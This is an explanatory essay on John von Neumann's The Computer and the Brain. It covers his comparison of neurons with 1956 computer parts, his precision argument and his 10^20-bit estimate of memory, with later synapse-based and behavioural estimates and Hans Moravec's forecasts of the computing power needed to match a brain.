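# John von Neumann's The Computer and the Brain and estimates of the brain's capacity

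## What does The Computer and the Brain argue?

*The Computer and the Brain* (1958) is a short, unfinished book by the mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957), after whom the standard design of the digital computer is named. He compares the computing machines of 1956 with the human nervous system, first by their parts and then by how they calculate. How much a brain stores and how fast it computes are easy to confuse in such a comparison. Von Neumann estimated that a brain stores about 10^20 bits, a bit being the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives. Later writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, estimated the brain's computing speed to forecast when computers would catch up.

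Early in 1955 Yale University invited von Neumann to give the Silliman Lectures, an annual series, in the spring of 1956. He had just taken a full-time post on the US Atomic Energy Commission, so he offered one week of lectures instead of the usual two. That August he fell ill with bone cancer, and by January 1956 he was in a wheelchair. He took the manuscript with him into Walter Reed Hospital in April, and died on 8 February 1957 without giving the lectures or finishing the manuscript. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, Yale published the unfinished manuscript in May 1958, with a preface in which his widow, Klara, recounts these events.

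On 20 September 1948, eight years before the planned lectures, von Neumann gave a talk titled *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena. He compared the brain's nerve cells, which number about 10^10, with the few thousand or ten thousand elements of a computing machine. He also argued that living organisms combine digital and analog processes, and that the advantage of digital machines is how far they can reduce error.

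### The parts compared

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a body, short branches that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries the cell's own signal away. The signal is an electrical pulse of about 50 millivolts that lasts about a thousandth of a second. It acts on other cells at junctions called synapses. The computers of 1956 used vacuum tubes and the newer transistors as switches. Von Neumann calls any basic switching part, living or manufactured, an active organ, and he compares measurements of the two kinds.

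Von Neumann measures speed by how soon a component is ready to work again. A pulse crosses a synapse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the neuron it triggers then needs about a hundredth of a second to recover before it responds normally to another pulse. He estimates the size of a neuron by dividing the brain's volume, about a litre, by its 10^10 neurons, and compares the result with the space that a few thousand transistors took up in a machine. He estimates each neuron's energy use by dividing the brain's 10 watts by the same number.

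| | Neuron | Tube or transistor, 1956 | Von Neumann's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | about 10^-2 s | 10^-6 to 10^-7 s | artificial parts lead by 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Volume per part | about 10^-7 cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | natural parts lead by 10^8 to 10^9 |
| Power per part | about 10^-9 W | 0.1 W (transistor), 5 to 10 W (tube) | natural parts lead by 10^8 to 10^9 |

The energy ratio is rougher than it looks, because a neuron uses 10^8 times less energy than a transistor but closer to 10^10 times less than a tube. But von Neumann had another way to check the size comparison. A neuron's membrane is about a thousand times thinner than the working gap inside a tube or transistor, and cubing that gives a volume ratio of about 10^9.

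Dividing neurons' advantage in size by their disadvantage in speed shows that, for the same volume or power, they performed about 10^4 times as many actions per second as the artificial components of 1956.

In their foreword to the 2000 edition, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland observe that microchips eliminated the neuron's advantage in size, at least for flat sheets of components. By their estimate, the desktop computers of that year had also increased the neuron's disadvantage in speed to a factor of about 10^7.

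### Parallel brains, serial machines

Based on these ratios, von Neumann expects large, efficient brains to be highly parallel, because their parts are small, slow and use little energy, so the way to get a lot done is to have very many of them work at once. He expects large, efficient computers to be serial, because their parts are bulky and fast, which makes it better to have a few of them do things in succession.

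Von Neumann warns that parallel and serial working are not freely interchangeable, which also undercuts his own figure of 10^4. Some operations depend on the results of others, so converting a serial procedure into a parallel one may be impossible or may require a different method. Converting a parallel procedure into a serial one requires more memory, because the machine must store intermediate results. A single figure of merit makes sense only for work that can be divided up without these constraints.

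Seventy years on, von Neumann's forecast about computers has failed for artificial intelligence, but his warning has held up well. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) credit much of the progress in machine learning to massively parallel hardware and to programs that suit it. Von Neumann expected computers to have few parts because the parts of his day were bulky, and that reason disappeared as parts shrank. But Liu and colleagues also argue that some problems are serial by nature. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy Sudoku at the same time, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others, so extra people don't help. Their formal argument assumes, as complexity theorists generally do, that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time have no fast parallel solution. It also concerns the general case of each problem, so a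 parallel shortcut may still work for most of the instances that arise in practice.

### How digital is a neuron?

A digital machine represents numbers with discrete markers, while an analog machine uses a continuously varying quantity, such as a voltage or the angle of a disk. Von Neumann begins his discussion of the brain by calling its functioning "prima facie digital", or digital at first sight. A neuron either sends its standard pulse or does not, and the pulse is almost the same whatever triggered it. So one can read a pulse as the digit 1 and its absence as 0. A neuron that fires only when two pulses arrive together performs the logical operation "and"; one that fires when either arrives performs "or". Together with "not", these are enough to build every other logical operation.

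He then retracts much of this. Few neurons have just two inputs. Many have synapses from a large number of other cells, sometimes hundreds, and whether such a cell fires may depend on how many pulses arrive, which synapses they reach, and how those synapses lie relative to one another. The pulses also don't have to be exactly simultaneous, since those that arrive within a short interval add together, and one that comes slightly late may still count in part. A tired neuron responds only to a stronger stimulus. Some fibres in the optic nerve respond to changes in the light rather than to its level.

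Von Neumann also says that processes in the body can alternate between digital and analog steps. Nerve pulses make a muscle contract or a gland secrete, which is an analog event. Receptors inside the body then sense the result and send new pulses, and the alternation may repeat several times. Genes are another of his examples, since they are digital but have chemical effects. He still thinks that the nervous system is probably digital for the most part, and that any analog effects would interact with the digital ones in a mixed system.

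If a cell responds to particular combinations of synapses, the synapse is a better candidate than the cell for the active organ. Von Neumann thinks that counting synapses may raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100, to between 10^11 and 10^12 active organs. The usual figure today is 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so his correction was in the right direction but much too small.

### The precision argument

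The most original part of the book concerns precision. Von Neumann starts by asking why the computers of 1956 carried ten or twelve decimal places, when engineering data are seldom good to more than three or four and nobody needs the answers to be better than that.

Von Neumann argues that computers need twelve decimals because their calculations are long. Each step introduces a small error, and these errors accumulate. If they are random, they partly cancel, so N steps multiply the error by about √N rather than N. Even a run of 48 hours and about 10^10 operations, extreme for the time, would multiply the error by only 10^5, which does not justify twelve decimals. Steps that magnify earlier errors do more damage. If every step enlarges an earlier error by 5 per cent, 425 steps enlarge it by a factor of 10^9, enough to move an error from the twelfth decimal place to the third.

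The nervous system must also do arithmetic. It keeps temperature, pressures and body chemistry within limits, and an engineer designing a controller for those jobs would express them as equations and inequalities. Judging by all experience with computers, the nervous system should therefore need ten or twelve decimals of precision. Von Neumann says that this conclusion was worth working out because of its "absolute implausibility".

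The way nerves send numbers makes this implausible. A stronger stimulus makes a fibre fire more often, usually between 50 and 200 times a second, and this rate carries the quantity. Such a code allows two or three decimals of precision, and even three looks generous. Earlier in the book, von Neumann calculates that a machine that represents numbers by pulse density needs about 100 pulses to fix a number to one part in 100, which takes a second at 100 pulses a second. In compensation, the code is more reliable than binary, because losing one pulse from a long train hardly alters the rate, while losing one from a binary number can turn the message into nonsense.

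Von Neumann concludes that the brain cannot be running long chains of dependent arithmetic, because at two or three decimal digits of precision the errors would swamp the result. Its computations must have little logical depth, meaning few steps that have to come one after another. As an example he points to the retina (the tissue on which Moravec would later base his own estimate), which reorganises the visual image considerably through three successive synapses. He also argues that the brain's code is statistical, with meaning carried by average pulse rates, and perhaps by correlations between different trains of pulses, rather than by the exact position of each mark. The brain's internal language is therefore not the language of mathematics. Written mathematics may be a secondary language built on top of it, much as one computer can imitate another by running a suitable program.

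Von Neumann's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports, for two reasons. First, the limit of two or three decimal places applies to a single fibre, and a nerve contains many. If 100 fibres carried the same quantity with independent errors, averaging them would add another decimal place. Second, the growth of errors depends on the method of calculation, and von Neumann remarks that much of the art of computing consists in keeping it down. Low precision therefore rules out long chains of steps only when the steps amplify errors.

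### Low precision in current machines

Von Neumann insisted that no known computing machine could work reliably at the brain's low level of precision. This was fair in 1956 but is no longer true. Artificial neural networks, which are programs that multiply and add very large arrays of adjustable numbers called weights, can do so.

Two to three decimals correspond to roughly 7 to 10 bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes 8-bit training as widely adopted and tests training in 4 bits. A 4-bit number in its format can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, and each block of sixteen numbers shares a scale factor that fits them to the data. NVIDIA trained a language model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), doing most of the arithmetic in this format. The model scored 62.58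 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 per cent for the same model trained in 8 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) scaled the method up to a model with 550 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At three points in the run, NVIDIA copied the model and continued training the copy in 16-bit numbers. The 4-bit version's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, was on average less than 0.4 per cent higher than that of the 16-bit copies.

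Neither model is 4-bit throughout. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the last 16 of the 108 layers stay in higher precision, along with several other components. The hardware multiplies 4-bit numbers but adds up the products in 32 bits. The master copy of the weights, which training adjusts in many tiny steps, is also in 32 bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights with every layer in 4 bits. It trained normally for about 300 billion tokens and then diverged, meaning that its error began to climb. They add that recipes that look equally good early in training can perform differently later.

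Rounding errors that consistently go one way add up in proportion to the number of steps, while random ones grow only as its square root. NVIDIA's engineers therefore round some quantities up or down at random, so that the errors average out. A trained network needs less precision. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek keeps 32-bit master weights during training, but when the model generates text, it uses 4-bit versions of the weights that take up much of its memory. The claim that no machine can work at such low precision is therefore false for running a network and partly false for training one. Where engineers still use extra digits, they do so largely for von Neumann's reason, that small errors accumulate over a long series of steps.

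These machines also weaken the link between low precision and low depth. A signal in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* passes through 108 layers in succession, most of them computing largely in 4 bits, whereas a signal in the retina passes through only three synapses. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a stricter measure of depth, which counts every operation on two numbers that has to wait for an earlier one. It finds that a single pass through Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, takes at most 11,662 steps. This figure can't be compared directly with the retina's three, because adding up many inputs takes several steps by the paper's count but only one synaptic stage by von Neumann's. By the paper's method, a toy network with only three layers of connections has a depth of 9.

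Brown-Cohen and colleagues nonetheless describe the language model much as von Neumann described the brain, as a system that does a vast amount in parallel but only a limited amount in series. The model gets past this limit by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and reading it back as input for the next pass. This resembles von Neumann's guess that the brain, though shallow and imprecise, may carry out deep reasoning through a second language built on top of its first.

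### The Churchlands' reading

The Churchlands build their foreword on the same argument. They write that if the brain were a serial digital computer, it would be a "tortoise" because its parts are slow and a "dunce" because its precision is low. They argue that it is neither because it is "a massively parallel analog machine". In their account, each synapse multiplies the incoming signal by some factor and each neuron adds up the results, all at the same time. With 10^14 synapses active perhaps 100 times a second, that comes to 10^16 operations a second. Von Neumann's figures, 10^10 neurons each able to fire about 100 times a second, imply only 10^12. Most of the difference comes from counting synapses instead of cells, as von Neumann had recommended.

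The parallel part of the Churchlands' reading is plainly in the book. *Von Neumann on the brain* objects that they overstate the analog part, since von Neumann never credits analog features with the brain's surprisingly good performance. That is true of his wording, and he does call the nervous system primarily digital. But he also titles his section on the nerve code "Not Digital but Statistical", and earlier he groups pulse density with analog methods in terms of precision. The Churchlands' inference is therefore reasonable, though von Neumann did not draw it himself.

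Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, goes much further in the other direction. He correctly stresses that most of von Neumann's comparison consists of differences, and he reads the phrase "absolute implausibility" as an admission that likening brains to computers leads to nonsense. But von Neumann was calling implausible the idea that the brain computes to twelve decimal places. He still called the nervous system a computing machine, though one that works by different rules.

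The Churchlands also look ahead to an electronic copy of a brain that would do a year's thinking in thirty seconds. Von Neumann sets no date for machine intelligence. The only dated forecast in his text is that switches would reach 10^-8 to 10^-9 seconds per action within a decade.

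## How did von Neumann reach 10^20 bits, and how much can a brain store?

Von Neumann estimated the brain's memory by working out how much information enters it in a lifetime and assuming it all stays there. He could not measure the memory directly, because nobody in 1956 knew where or how the brain keeps what it learns. He compared this ignorance to that of the Greeks, who suspected the mind was in the diaphragm. His main reason for thinking the brain has a memory organ was that every computer had needed one.

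Von Neumann lists several forms that the memory might take. Frequent use might make a nerve cell easier to trigger, or strengthen a connection between cells. The second idea is close to today's view that the brain stores memories largely in the strengths of its synapses. Genes are a form of memory too, and some chemical states in the body may perpetuate themselves. Cells that excite one another in a loop could also hold information, but he doubts that the brain relies on them much, because they would use up nerve cells, the brain's active organs. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, kept its numbers in pairs of vacuum tubes that worked this way. It had 22,000 tubes but only a few hundred bits of fast memory.

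### The calculation

A receptor, in von Neumann's terms, is a nerve cell that responds to something other than nerve pulses, such as light, pressure or a chemical change in the body. He supposes that a standard receptor accepts about 14 distinct impressions a second and that each is worth one bit. He then treats all 10^10 nerve cells as receptors and assumes a life of 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds:

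- 14 bits per second × 10^10 cells = 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second
- 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second × 2 × 10^9 seconds = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

That is about 35 million terabytes. Von Neumann presents it only as a "rough orienting" estimate. The 1.4 × 10^11 figure is a rate of input, so it can be converted into an amount of memory only if the brain keeps everything it receives.

Von Neumann gives no source for the 14 impressions a second, but the number is reasonable. By his own account of the nerve code, a fibre needs about a second to signal a number to one part in 100, which comes to 6.6 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that a nerve pulse carries about 2 bits. A typical cell in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires only a few times a second, so at that rate it transmits about 10 bits a second.

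Treating every nerve cell as a receptor is harder to defend, because most cells in the brain get their input from other nerve cells. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather at least 10^9 bits a second. If the true figure is close to that minimum, von Neumann's rate is more than a hundred times too high.

Adding up the cells also assumes that no two of them carry the same information. In the eye, at least, their signals overlap a great deal. According to Zheng and Meister, the 6 million cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second, but the million fibres of its optic nerve carry at most 10^8, so the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold. Von Neumann also ignores redundancy when he measures text. He counts a printed character as 6.45 bits because it is one of 88 possibilities, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit.

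The assumption that most weakens von Neumann's estimate is that the brain never erases anything. He says there is "some evidence" for this but doesn't say what it is. He thinks impressions may leave the centre of attention but remain in the nervous system. The inventor Ray Kurzweil rejects this in his foreword to the 2012 edition of von Neumann's book. His main objection is that people remember only a very small fraction of their experience, and remember it as high-level patterns, not as a recording. He invites readers to recall their last walk and say who the fifth person they passed was, or what was in the second shop window. He also considers 14 inputs per neuron per second too low by a factor of at least 1,000, which on its own would raise the total to more than 10^23 bits. (He puts the average neuron at about 1,000 connections, so he is apparently counting what a neuron receives, whereas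 Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second are what it sends.)

Kurzweil's test shows that people can't retrieve such details. Von Neumann could have accepted this, since he distinguished memories that can't be retrieved from memories that have been lost. More sensitive memory tests and measurements of how much a synapse can store are better evidence against him.

### The comparison with computers

Von Neumann thought his result plausible because the brain's lead over a computer in memory was, in his view, not unreasonably larger than its lead in active organs. His own figures don't support this. A well-balanced machine of 1956 had about 10^4 active organs and 10^5 to 10^6 bits of memory. The brain's 10^10 nerve cells are 10^6 times the machine's active organs, but his estimate of 2.8 × 10^20 bits is roughly 10^14 to 10^15 times its memory.

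Such a machine had 10 to 100 bits for each active organ. At the same ratio, a brain with 10^10 cells would have only 10^11 to 10^12 bits. Counting synapses instead of cells, as von Neumann suggested, raises this to at most 10^14 bits, based on his estimate of the number of synapses. He expected serial machines to need more memory than parallel ones, so the brain, which works in parallel, should need fewer bits per active organ than a computer. Yet his estimate of the brain's capacity gives it 28 billion bits per nerve cell.

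The machine's ratio is a weak guide to the brain's in any case. ENIAC had far less than one bit per tube, and the ratio rose by a factor of hundreds in about ten years, once engineers began building memories from cheaper parts such as magnetic cores. Von Neumann notes that the brain, too, may store its memories in something quite different from its active organs. So the comparison neither supports nor refutes the figure of 10^20 bits.

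### Impressions, not impulses

Later writers often misdescribe the calculation. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, calls 10^20 bits an estimate of "all the neural impulses conducted in the brain during a lifetime". The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), describe it in much the same way. Von Neumann actually counts the impressions that nerve cells accept as receptors, not the pulses they send. The mistake is understandable because he includes every nerve cell in his count. If all 10^10 cells fired at his usual rate of 50 to 200 pulses a second for 60 years, they would send between 10^21 and 4 × 10^21 pulses, up to 14 times his total.

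Von Neumann estimated the brain's input and then assumed, wrongly, that the brain retains all of it. It is a mistake to read him as confusing the number of impulses, which measures how active a brain is, with the amount it stores.

### Counting synapses

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing had reported much lower estimates of the brain's storage, from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he leaned towards the lower values. He thought most of this capacity probably held visual impressions and only a very small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking. He would therefore have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits to play his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits.

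Most modern estimates of the brain's capacity multiply the number of synapses by an assumed number of bits per synapse. Merkle cites counts of 10^13 to 10^15 synapses, with a few bits each. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives 10 to 100 terabytes, or roughly 10^14 to 10^15 bits, as the usual range among computational neuroscientists, based on one byte (8 bits) per synapse. At one byte each, AI Impacts' own count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses would give 180 to 320 terabytes, but it keeps the lower range because that is the common view, according to a 2012 magazine article. It also lists reasons to distrust the method: a synapse may hold more or less than a byte, some synapses may store nothing, some information may be stored elsewhere, and synapses are not independent of one another.

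Von Neumann's total is far too large for the brain's synapses to store, because each of the 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would have to hold between 280,000 and 2.8 million bits.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, replaced the assumed number of bits with a measurement. Stronger synapses are larger, so a synapse's size can stand in for its strength. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, and found 449 synapses in it. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same branch of the receiving cell. The two have had the same history of signals and should be equally strong, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

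Bartol and colleagues compared 17 such pairs, seven of them from two other animals. The sizes within a pair typically varied by only about 8 per cent, while the largest synapses in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. That range has room for about 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69 per cent of the time. A synapse that can take any of 26 sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold makes little difference. However, both estimates rely on a small sample from one part of the rat brain.

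Synapses also often fail to transmit signals, so a synapse must average over many pulses to set its strength this precisely, which makes such changes slow. Bartol and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 22 minutes for a synapse that receives one pulse a second and responds to one in ten.

News coverage, such as Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, presented the finding as a large increase. Research & Development World quotes the researchers as saying that earlier estimates may have been an order of magnitude too low. Whether 4.7 bits per synapse is an increase depends on the earlier figure, since it is nearly five times the capacity of a synapse that holds a single bit but less than the byte that AI Impacts describes as the usual assumption. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the total is 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 bits. At von Neumann's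 rate of input, the lower capacity would fill up in less than an hour.

Later measurements were somewhat lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed synapses from the same region of the rat hippocampus with a different statistical method. They found 24 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to 4.1 to 4.6 bits. In 2023, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimated 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals, or between 4 and 10 distinguishable states. For synapse volume in the rat hippocampus, it found 2.7 to 2.8 bits, and it attributes the difference from some earlier results to the method of estimation. These differences are small compared with the factor of at least 60,000 between von Neumann's total and all of these estimates.

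A brain may not be able to retrieve all the information that the states of its synapses could hold. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a theoretical paper from 2014, points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could read out all those states, while a network has to recover its memories from the firing of its cells. The paper also points out that cells can grow new synapses, and that the choice of where to grow one carries information that measurements of synapse size leave out. A choice among 1,000 possible partners, for example, carries about 10 bits, twice as much as the strength of the synapse.

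### Measuring what people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Landauer made a behavioural memory estimate, which infers the amount of stored information from what people can be shown to remember rather than from the brain's parts. According to Merkle, Landauer analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took a test, often true-or-false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would improve their score. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to measure how well an intelligent person could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the groups' scores into bits and divided it by the time spent learning.

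Landauer found that people remembered close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle considers this total accurate only to within a factor of ten. Landauer also made an estimate from the number of words that Stanford students knew, at 30 to 50 bits a word, and got the same order of magnitude.

These tests are better evidence against von Neumann's assumption than Kurzweil's walk is, because recognition picks up traces too faint for people to recall unaided. If the brain kept every impression, people should recognise far more than they do. But the estimate omits working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and motor skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer (1988) stated the estimate's scope in the title of his reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People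 Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

Zheng and Meister reached a similar conclusion by measuring how fast people take in and act on information. An expert typist produces about 10 characters a second, or 10 bits a second at 1 bit per character of English. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits. The human genome could add at most 6 × 10^9 bits, even if every part of it shaped the brain's wiring.

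The table spreads each total over 10^14 synapses, the lower end of the usual range.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total bits | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | all input to the nerve cells in 60 years | 2.8 × 10^20 | 2,800,000 |
| Bartol and colleagues | distinguishable strengths of synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 | 4.7 |
| Zheng and Meister | the most a person could learn in 100 years, plus the genome | 3.6 × 10^10 | 0.0004 |
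| Landauer | what people retain over a lifetime | just over 10^9 | 0.00001 |

The three lower estimates are compatible, because a synapse count measures how much the brain could store, while a behavioural estimate measures how much of that capacity people demonstrably use. Zheng and Meister suggest that the spare capacity lets the brain store information inefficiently, with a great deal of redundancy.

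Their critics mostly object to the figure of 10 bits a second. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). He and a colleague, Pruszynski, later argued in a published comment that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information that passes through a person (summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that the existing measurements cover only information that affects the outcome of a fixed task. They count which key a typist presses, for instance, but not how hard.

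Zheng and Meister had anticipated a version of this objection, that the brain might absorb a lot from the senses without people being aware of it. They reply that nobody can test the idea in its general form, because an animal can show what it knows only through its behaviour, at 10 bits a second. This is too strong, because an experimenter can show someone thousands of pictures, test them on a random sample and estimate from that how much they remember in total. Landauer's data, which came from recognition tests, suggest that the rate is low for pictures, words and music.

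Zheng and Meister's other reply concerns kittens whose visual cortex partly rewired itself because they were raised among vertical stripes. They calculate that even a kitten that perfectly learned the narrower range of orientations, 40 degrees instead of 360, would have gained only about 3 bits. This calculation works for a simple statistic that applies across the whole visual field, but we can learn little from it about motor skills, which Landauer's tests also left out.

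Motor learning could therefore raise the behavioural estimates considerably. But to fill even 5 × 10^14 bits of synaptic storage in 100 years, a person would have to retain about 160,000 bits every second, day and night. Raw sensory input, at 10^9 bits a second, would fill the same storage in six days, so the brain has to discard or compress nearly all of it for the storage to last a lifetime.

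## How did Moravec estimate the computing power that would match a brain?

Between the 1970s and 1998, Moravec made three estimates of the computing speed needed to match a human brain: about 10^12, 10^13 and 10^14 operations per second. He based the first mainly on the number of neurons and how often they can switch. For the other two, he estimated how much computing the retina does and scaled it up to the whole brain.

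Moravec became interested in the question at Stanford in the 1970s, while programming a vehicle to steer around obstacles using a television camera. He used a PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, which ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Moravec (1976) explains in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the computer took several minutes to process each picture.

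### Counting switches

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec estimates that a brain is about a million times faster than a PDP-10. He measures speed by how many different states a system could move into each second, expressed in bits. (These bits per second describe computing speed, not storage.) He assumes that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or does not and can change a thousand times a second:

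- 40 × 10^9 neurons × 1 bit × 1,000 changes per second = 4 × 10^13 bits per second

Each PDP-10 instruction was one of about 2^27 possibilities, so a million instructions a second came to at most 27 million bits per second. Moravec lowers this to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. The brain was therefore between 1.5 and 5 million times faster, which he rounds to a million. A million 1-MIPS machines would carry out 10^12 instructions per second.

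Moravec also compared the brain and the PDP-10 at vision. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges, and the eye handles about ten images a second. If the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, the visual system performs 10,000 such operations a second on images of a million points. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this factor to 100,000 because a computer doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he adds that the visual cortex makes up about a tenth of the brain, which brings the factor for the whole brain back to a million. But the size of the cut was a guess, so the agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for the estimate.

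In his neuron calculation, Moravec counts neurons, treats them as switches and multiplies by their speed, as von Neumann did in his comparison of parts. Von Neumann's figures also give 10^12, but the match is a coincidence, because Moravec assumes four times as many neurons and a rate ten times higher, and reaches 10^12 only by converting bits into computer instructions.

There is no sign that Moravec took the method from von Neumann. The 1976 essay does not list *The Computer and the Brain* among its references, and neither does his 1998 paper, which has two references. The 1978 version of *Today's Computers* mentions von Neumann and Turing in its opening paragraph as scientists who hoped that machines might think, but it does not cite the book.

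### From the retina to the whole brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988), starting from the retina. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he estimated a computer would need 10^9 operations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, then scaled this up in proportion to the number of neurons to get 10^13 for the whole brain. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) equates the retina with one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time, and the brain with ten thousand of them.

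Each of the optic nerve's million fibres signals differences in brightness, across space or over time, in one small patch of the image. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) treats this as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a video image.

- 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
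- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume divided by the retina's) = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the brain

Moravec's estimate for the retina is still 10^9, as in *Mind Children*. The total is ten times higher because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

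Scaling by neuron count would change the estimate even more. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so the estimate for the brain would be 10^12 instructions per second instead of 10^14. The retina's 10^9 instructions per second come to 10 per neuron, while Moravec's total for the brain comes to 1,000 per neuron, so he is assuming that an average brain neuron does a hundred times as much computing as an average retinal one.

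The volume ratio is approximate. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would be 1/30,000 of the brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres, so his factor of 100,000 holds only if the retina is less than a third of that size. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he scales by weight instead and gets almost the same total, but calls this scaling "a risky extrapolation".

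Von Neumann had used the retina to show how much the nervous system can do in only three successive steps. Moravec used it to estimate how many computer instructions match a given amount of nerve tissue. He could do this because engineers had by then written programs for a similar task. He didn't need to know how often a neuron fires or what a synapse does, as long as the program's output was equivalent to the retina's.

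### What the estimate assumes about software

Moravec's figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not for simulating a brain cell by cell. He says 1,000 instructions per second are probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second.

In *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay from 2000, Moravec describes a tradeoff between computing power and the difficulty of developing the programs. Simulating every neuron would take more computing power, perhaps much more, but if scientists had good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of the brain, they would not have to invent efficient programs for each function. Imitating larger parts of the brain more abstractly would take less power, but the programs would be harder to find. The computing power needed to match a brain therefore depends on how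 good the software is.

### Memory and chess as checks

Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately from its speed. He took 100 trillion synapses and supposed that each could hold one byte, which gives 10^14 bytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits. That is a few hundred thousand times less than von Neumann's 10^20 bits, and less than twice what Bartol and colleagues' later measurements imply for the same number of synapses. It is far more than the trillion bits of bulk storage that Moravec had suggested in 1976 for a machine equivalent to a brain.

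Moravec noticed that 10^14 bytes is 100 million megabytes, which matches his 100 million MIPS. Computers had always had roughly one megabyte per MIPS, from early machines with a few thousand bytes and a few thousand calculations per second to the supercomputers of the 1990s, with a trillion of each. A machine with this ratio can run through its whole memory in about a second. The match depends on the assumption of one byte per synapse and on scaling by volume. With his earlier figure of 10^13 operations per second, the brain would have ten times too much memory for its speed.

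His other check was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second on specialised chips. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported the estimate.

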